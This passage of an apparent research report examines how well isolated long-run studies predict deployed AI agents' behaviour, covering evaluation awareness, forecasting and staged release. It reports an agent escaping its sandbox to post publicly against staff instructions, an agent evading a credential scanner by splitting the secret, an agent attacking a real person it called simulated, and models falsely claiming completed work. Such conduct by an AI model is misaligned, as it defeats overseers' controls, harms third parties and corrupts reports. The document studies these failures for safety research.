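An isolated study could be too pessimistic, because in real deployment a user might have caught a mistake like the one the backup agent made on day 3. It could also be too optimistic, because a deployed agent may have permission to take actions with consequences outside its own environment. At a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 270 actions a day would take about two irreversible ones, and in deployment these might be emails to customers.

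Supervision also changes while agents are in use. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Part of this difference may arise because people who keep using the tool differ from those who stop. If skipped checks become more common after three months in a real office, the agent may have changed, or its user may have stopped looking at each step. A study with fixed supervision can detect only a change in the agent.

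Real deployment also involves many more agents than a study does. In a later analysis of about 235,000 people's sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At that rate, 235,000 people would total 4.7 million hours of use in a week, or 27 times the example study's total. (An hour of use isn't quite an agent-hour, since the agent may be waiting for its user.) Something that happens once in a million hours would occur about five times a week among them, but would have a 16% chance of occurring at all in the example study, even if the study's hours were independent.

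### When agents suspect a test

Evaluation awareness can make misbehaviour look rarer or more common than it would be in deployment. A model may behave better than it would at work if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, but it may also do things it would not do to real people if it thinks its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured these two suspicions separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

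To measure test awareness, researchers can count how often a model says unprompted that it suspects a test, or show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness and answers to a direct question as closer to an upper bound. A model may suspect a test without writing it down, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may never have wondered about it on its own.

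How often a model identifies tests when asked can differ greatly from how often it mentions being tested unprompted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts. It identified 98.9–100% of runs from standard evaluations as tests, and mistook 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Its unprompted remarks about being tested were much rarer. The table compares these results with those from AISI's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) and from *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots.

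| Measured by | Model and setting | What the model did unprompted | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 preview, simulated AI research | Mentioned that it might be in a test | 13–17% |
| Souly and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, same setting | Same | 27–36% |
| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, tests for scheming | Reasoned that it was in a test of its conduct | 26.8% |
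| Williams and colleagues | GPT-5.2, real conversations | Same | 0.018% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Claude Mythos 5, simulated hacking exercises | Considered that its conduct might be under test | 2% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, same exercises | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | 89% |
| *SayDo* | Several models, hazardous robot tasks | Suspected a test | 19% for single replies, 6% for continuous control |

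A model with a low share in this table may still be aware that it is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it described a conduct test 45% of the time. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as several loosely related phenomena instead of one property that a model has or lacks.

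The evidence on how much awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half of all episodes, the measured rate would be about 32% instead of 39%, a fairly small error. But suspicion doesn't always prevent harm. One model wrote that the right answer in this test might be to refuse, then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done" and poured.

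Anthropic judged the effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour to be modest but worth watching. It later found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more often than earlier models. Other research cited in *Xeno-Interpretability* found that removing this kind of reasoning could make covert misbehaviour more common. That result is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of episodes.

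Agents also suspect a simulation when there isn't one. Tekofsky reports that AI Village agents in late 2025 often assumed they were in training or under evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it was "Day 274, December 31st, 2025 in this simulation", although its emails could reach real people. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for simulation awareness in its internal deployment. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling him simulated. Researchers therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the agent said it was in a simulation.

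### Why months may add clues

None of these measurements covers months, and a long study gives agents more time to find clues. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance per day of noticing something decisive, such as a correspondent who answers in seconds at four in the morning. By day 180, the chance that a given agent has noticed would be 16%, and the chance that at least one agent in a world of ten has noticed would be 83%. That agent can tell the others and record the discovery in its notes, so the suspicion would remain after every compaction.

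Suspicion can also grow without new clues. Järviniemi and colleagues questioned copies of Mythos 5 after each step of a recreated attack. As the task went on, the model claimed more often that its target was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. In other answers it cited the year, 2026, as a sign that the environment was synthetic, though Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. If agents in the example study become careless on day 90, the cause may be a growing belief that nothing they do matters. The drift would be real, but the artificial setting might have produced it.

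Tests are easier to pass off as real use when the task is ordinary. Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding tasks in an environment that closely imitated Claude Code, and the best model distinguished the results from real use with only 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In the same environment, models could still recognise scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotage as tests. Souly and colleagues point out that an unusual task would also arouse suspicion in deployment, so a test can be representative even if its task makes the model suspicious.

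Ahlqvist and colleagues made simulated conversations more realistic by having a model criticise and revise each step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rated the simulation as more realistic than a real transcript 26% of the time, up from 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. If the two were equally realistic, the figure would be 50%. The extra realism also changed which misbehaviour appeared. GPT-5.5 stopped taking drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, because the revised scenarios left it other options. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it hadn't, partly because the revised tasks were longer.

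This is a reason for the example study to use routine office jobs rather than staged crises. The monthly probes could also include a question about whether the copies think they are in a test.

### Models that are gone before the results arrive

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT in October, though not from the API that companies use to build their own agents. The example study's main run would take about the same six months. Four weeks of boundary tests beforehand and two months of reruns afterward would bring the whole study to almost nine months. Its results would still be useful to a company running GPT-5.5 through the API, but most ChatGPT users would have a different model by then.

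A model's successor may behave very differently. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Developer | Model | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
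| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

GPT-5.5's clean record was a poor guide to its successors' behavior, as was Mythos 5's behavior to that of Mythos 5.1. Test awareness complicates both comparisons. Astra usually said that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high as a guide to real exercises. Anthropic's newer models were much quicker to suspect a test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the fall from 60% reflects better conduct.

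Findings about a scaffold should stay valid longer than findings about a model. If a summary leaves out a rule, any model that reads the summary will miss that rule, even if newer models write better summaries. The week-long update test in restored worlds shows how a new model handles another model's history, but not what notes the new model would have written itself over six months.

### What OpenAI found in internal use

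Real use can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-release evaluations had not captured.

In one case, the model was working on a speed competition for training language models. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the competition's instructions were to post them on GitHub. The sandbox blocked public posting, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Several competitors used the method before OpenAI withdrew the post, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 later found it during another organisation's evaluation and built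 on it. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them at runtime, so the complete credential never passed through the scanner.

OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

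OpenAI investigated its own model and published no count of users, hours or incidents, so we can tell from its account that such failures can happen, but not how often. If OpenAI used the replayed cases to develop the safeguards, the replay is mainly evidence that they would catch a repeat of those cases. The weeks without serious incidents cover only this internal deployment, and a week before the post, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

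Finding the escape required a persistent model, a real restriction and a reason for the model to get around it. It didn't require a six-month study, since the escape took an hour. An isolated study with all three conditions might well have found the failure without a public post.

### A forecast checked against real use

Williams and colleagues predicted how often a new model would misbehave, then compared the predictions with its behaviour after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A judge model sorted the replies into 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. After release, the same judge labelled real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

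The forecasts correctly predicted whether the real rate of disallowed content would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 (the 95% interval for the success rate is 64% to 99.8%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, did so in seven.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. In 11 of the 20 categories, the forecasts were closer than a simple guess that nothing would change, but they were no better on average. They were closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change that much.

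One forecast underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and behaves as if it had searched for something, by a factor of 21. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated set-up and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, even with conversations from the older model. This suggests that, in isolated studies, reproducing the tools accurately may matter more than exactly copying the users' mix of requests.

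These forecasts covered single replies, and agents' behaviour is harder to forecast. One simulator was given access to the original code, past tool results and read-only network services. Another model mistook the agent work it produced for real work 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked this access. When the original agent's model was run again in this simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to its real ones, though this is an easier test than predicting how a new model will behave.

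In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions for three recent models were within a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents' work than for the rest. Old chats are apparently of little use for predicting how agents behave, and presumably of even less use for agents with months of notes.

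The rate of misbehaviour in real deployment also changes over time. In ChatGPT, the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A prediction for six months should therefore give a range and state which weeks it covers.

### Do simulated societies show how agents will behave?

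Emergence argues that its simulated towns come closer to real deployment than short tests do. Akkil and colleagues say that drift, group decisions and influence between different models appear only over time, and that autonomous systems may run for weeks or months. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, company representatives wrote on Emergence's blog that the platform gives a far more realistic picture of these behaviours. Verdict reports that the company also concluded that safeguards inside the model are not enough for real systems in finance, telecoms, robotics and vehicles.

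Belinda Chiera of Adelaide University's Industrial AI Research Centre agrees that short tests reveal too little about drift. But she told Live Science that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She sees the towns as a way to "stress-test a possibility space rather than a direct forecast". She would start with short sandboxed tests and use long ones to study persistence and interaction.

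Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, considers such projects useful for generating hypotheses but not ready to support certification or strong claims about autonomy. He worries most that people read too much into single runs. He says the results become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain the sudden changes they see. He also thinks that many supposedly autonomous agents are following detailed guidance. The town prompt, which listed punching as a way to gain influence, is consistent with this.

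Emergence is right that run length matters, since a one-week run would have missed all the deception in its Claude town. The towns show that particular models can steal and commit arson when they have the tools and need credits to survive, but they don't predict how agents will behave in real deployment. The AI Village has run models from several companies for more than a year, each with its own computer. The failures Tekofsky describes there are mostly invented facts, spam and shared false beliefs. Those agents had no tool for arson and didn't need to compete for energy, which suggests that the rules of a simulated world largely determine which misbehaviour can appear in it.

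Emergence could strengthen its case by publishing predictions about a real group of agents before the group starts work. It would have to predict the rates of behaviours that can happen in an office, such as taking a colleague's computing budget.

### Staged release and a direct test of transfer

In a staged release, a company gives an agent to a few users, monitors it closely, and expands access only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI recommends this approach based on its internal deployment, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Anthropic also calls for monitoring after release, because supervision depends on users and products as well as the model. Both companies sell these agents, but their own findings support the advice.

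After T agent-hours without an event, the event rate could still be as high as 3/T, by the rule of three. If the next stage involves g times as many hours, the company should be prepared for up to 3g events. Moving from 100 agents to 1,000 for the same period could therefore bring 30 events after a first stage with none, even if every hour is independent and the users are similar. That may be acceptable if the events are false entries in a draft report, but if they are losses of customer data, the company would need much smaller increases between stages or software that blocks the action.

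Staged release also puts real people at risk, and it reveals problems that develop slowly only late. Thirty days after release, no deployed agent has more than 30 days of notes. A company could keep agents in isolated worlds running two or three months ahead of its oldest deployed agents. If the isolated agents start skipping checks on day 60, staff can look for the same change in the deployed ones before they reach day 60.

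Researchers could also measure directly how much isolation changes behaviour. With everyone's consent, they might recruit 20 offices that use the same agent and copy each agent's complete state on day 60. For the next 30 days, the originals would keep working in their offices while the copies worked in isolation, with recorded services and simulated colleagues. Each pair would start with the same history, so a consistent difference between originals and copies would come from their surroundings. Suppose the originals skipped more checks than their copies in 15 of the 20 pairs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 4% of the time.

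A separate test would compare forecasts with outcomes over the agent's whole lifetime. Before release, the researchers would publish the rates they expect for a few behaviours at 30, 90 and 180 days, based only on isolated worlds. They would then measure those rates in the offices, using the same judge model and new human labels. The forecasts should at least be more accurate than either of two simple assumptions, that agents behave on day 180 as they did on day 1 and that they behave like the previous model.

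Researchers can't rely on asking agents what they would do, because the answers can differ from what the agents actually do. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated AISI's incident from the moment before the attack, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. The more of this information Mythos 5 had, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task with all 16 pieces, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.
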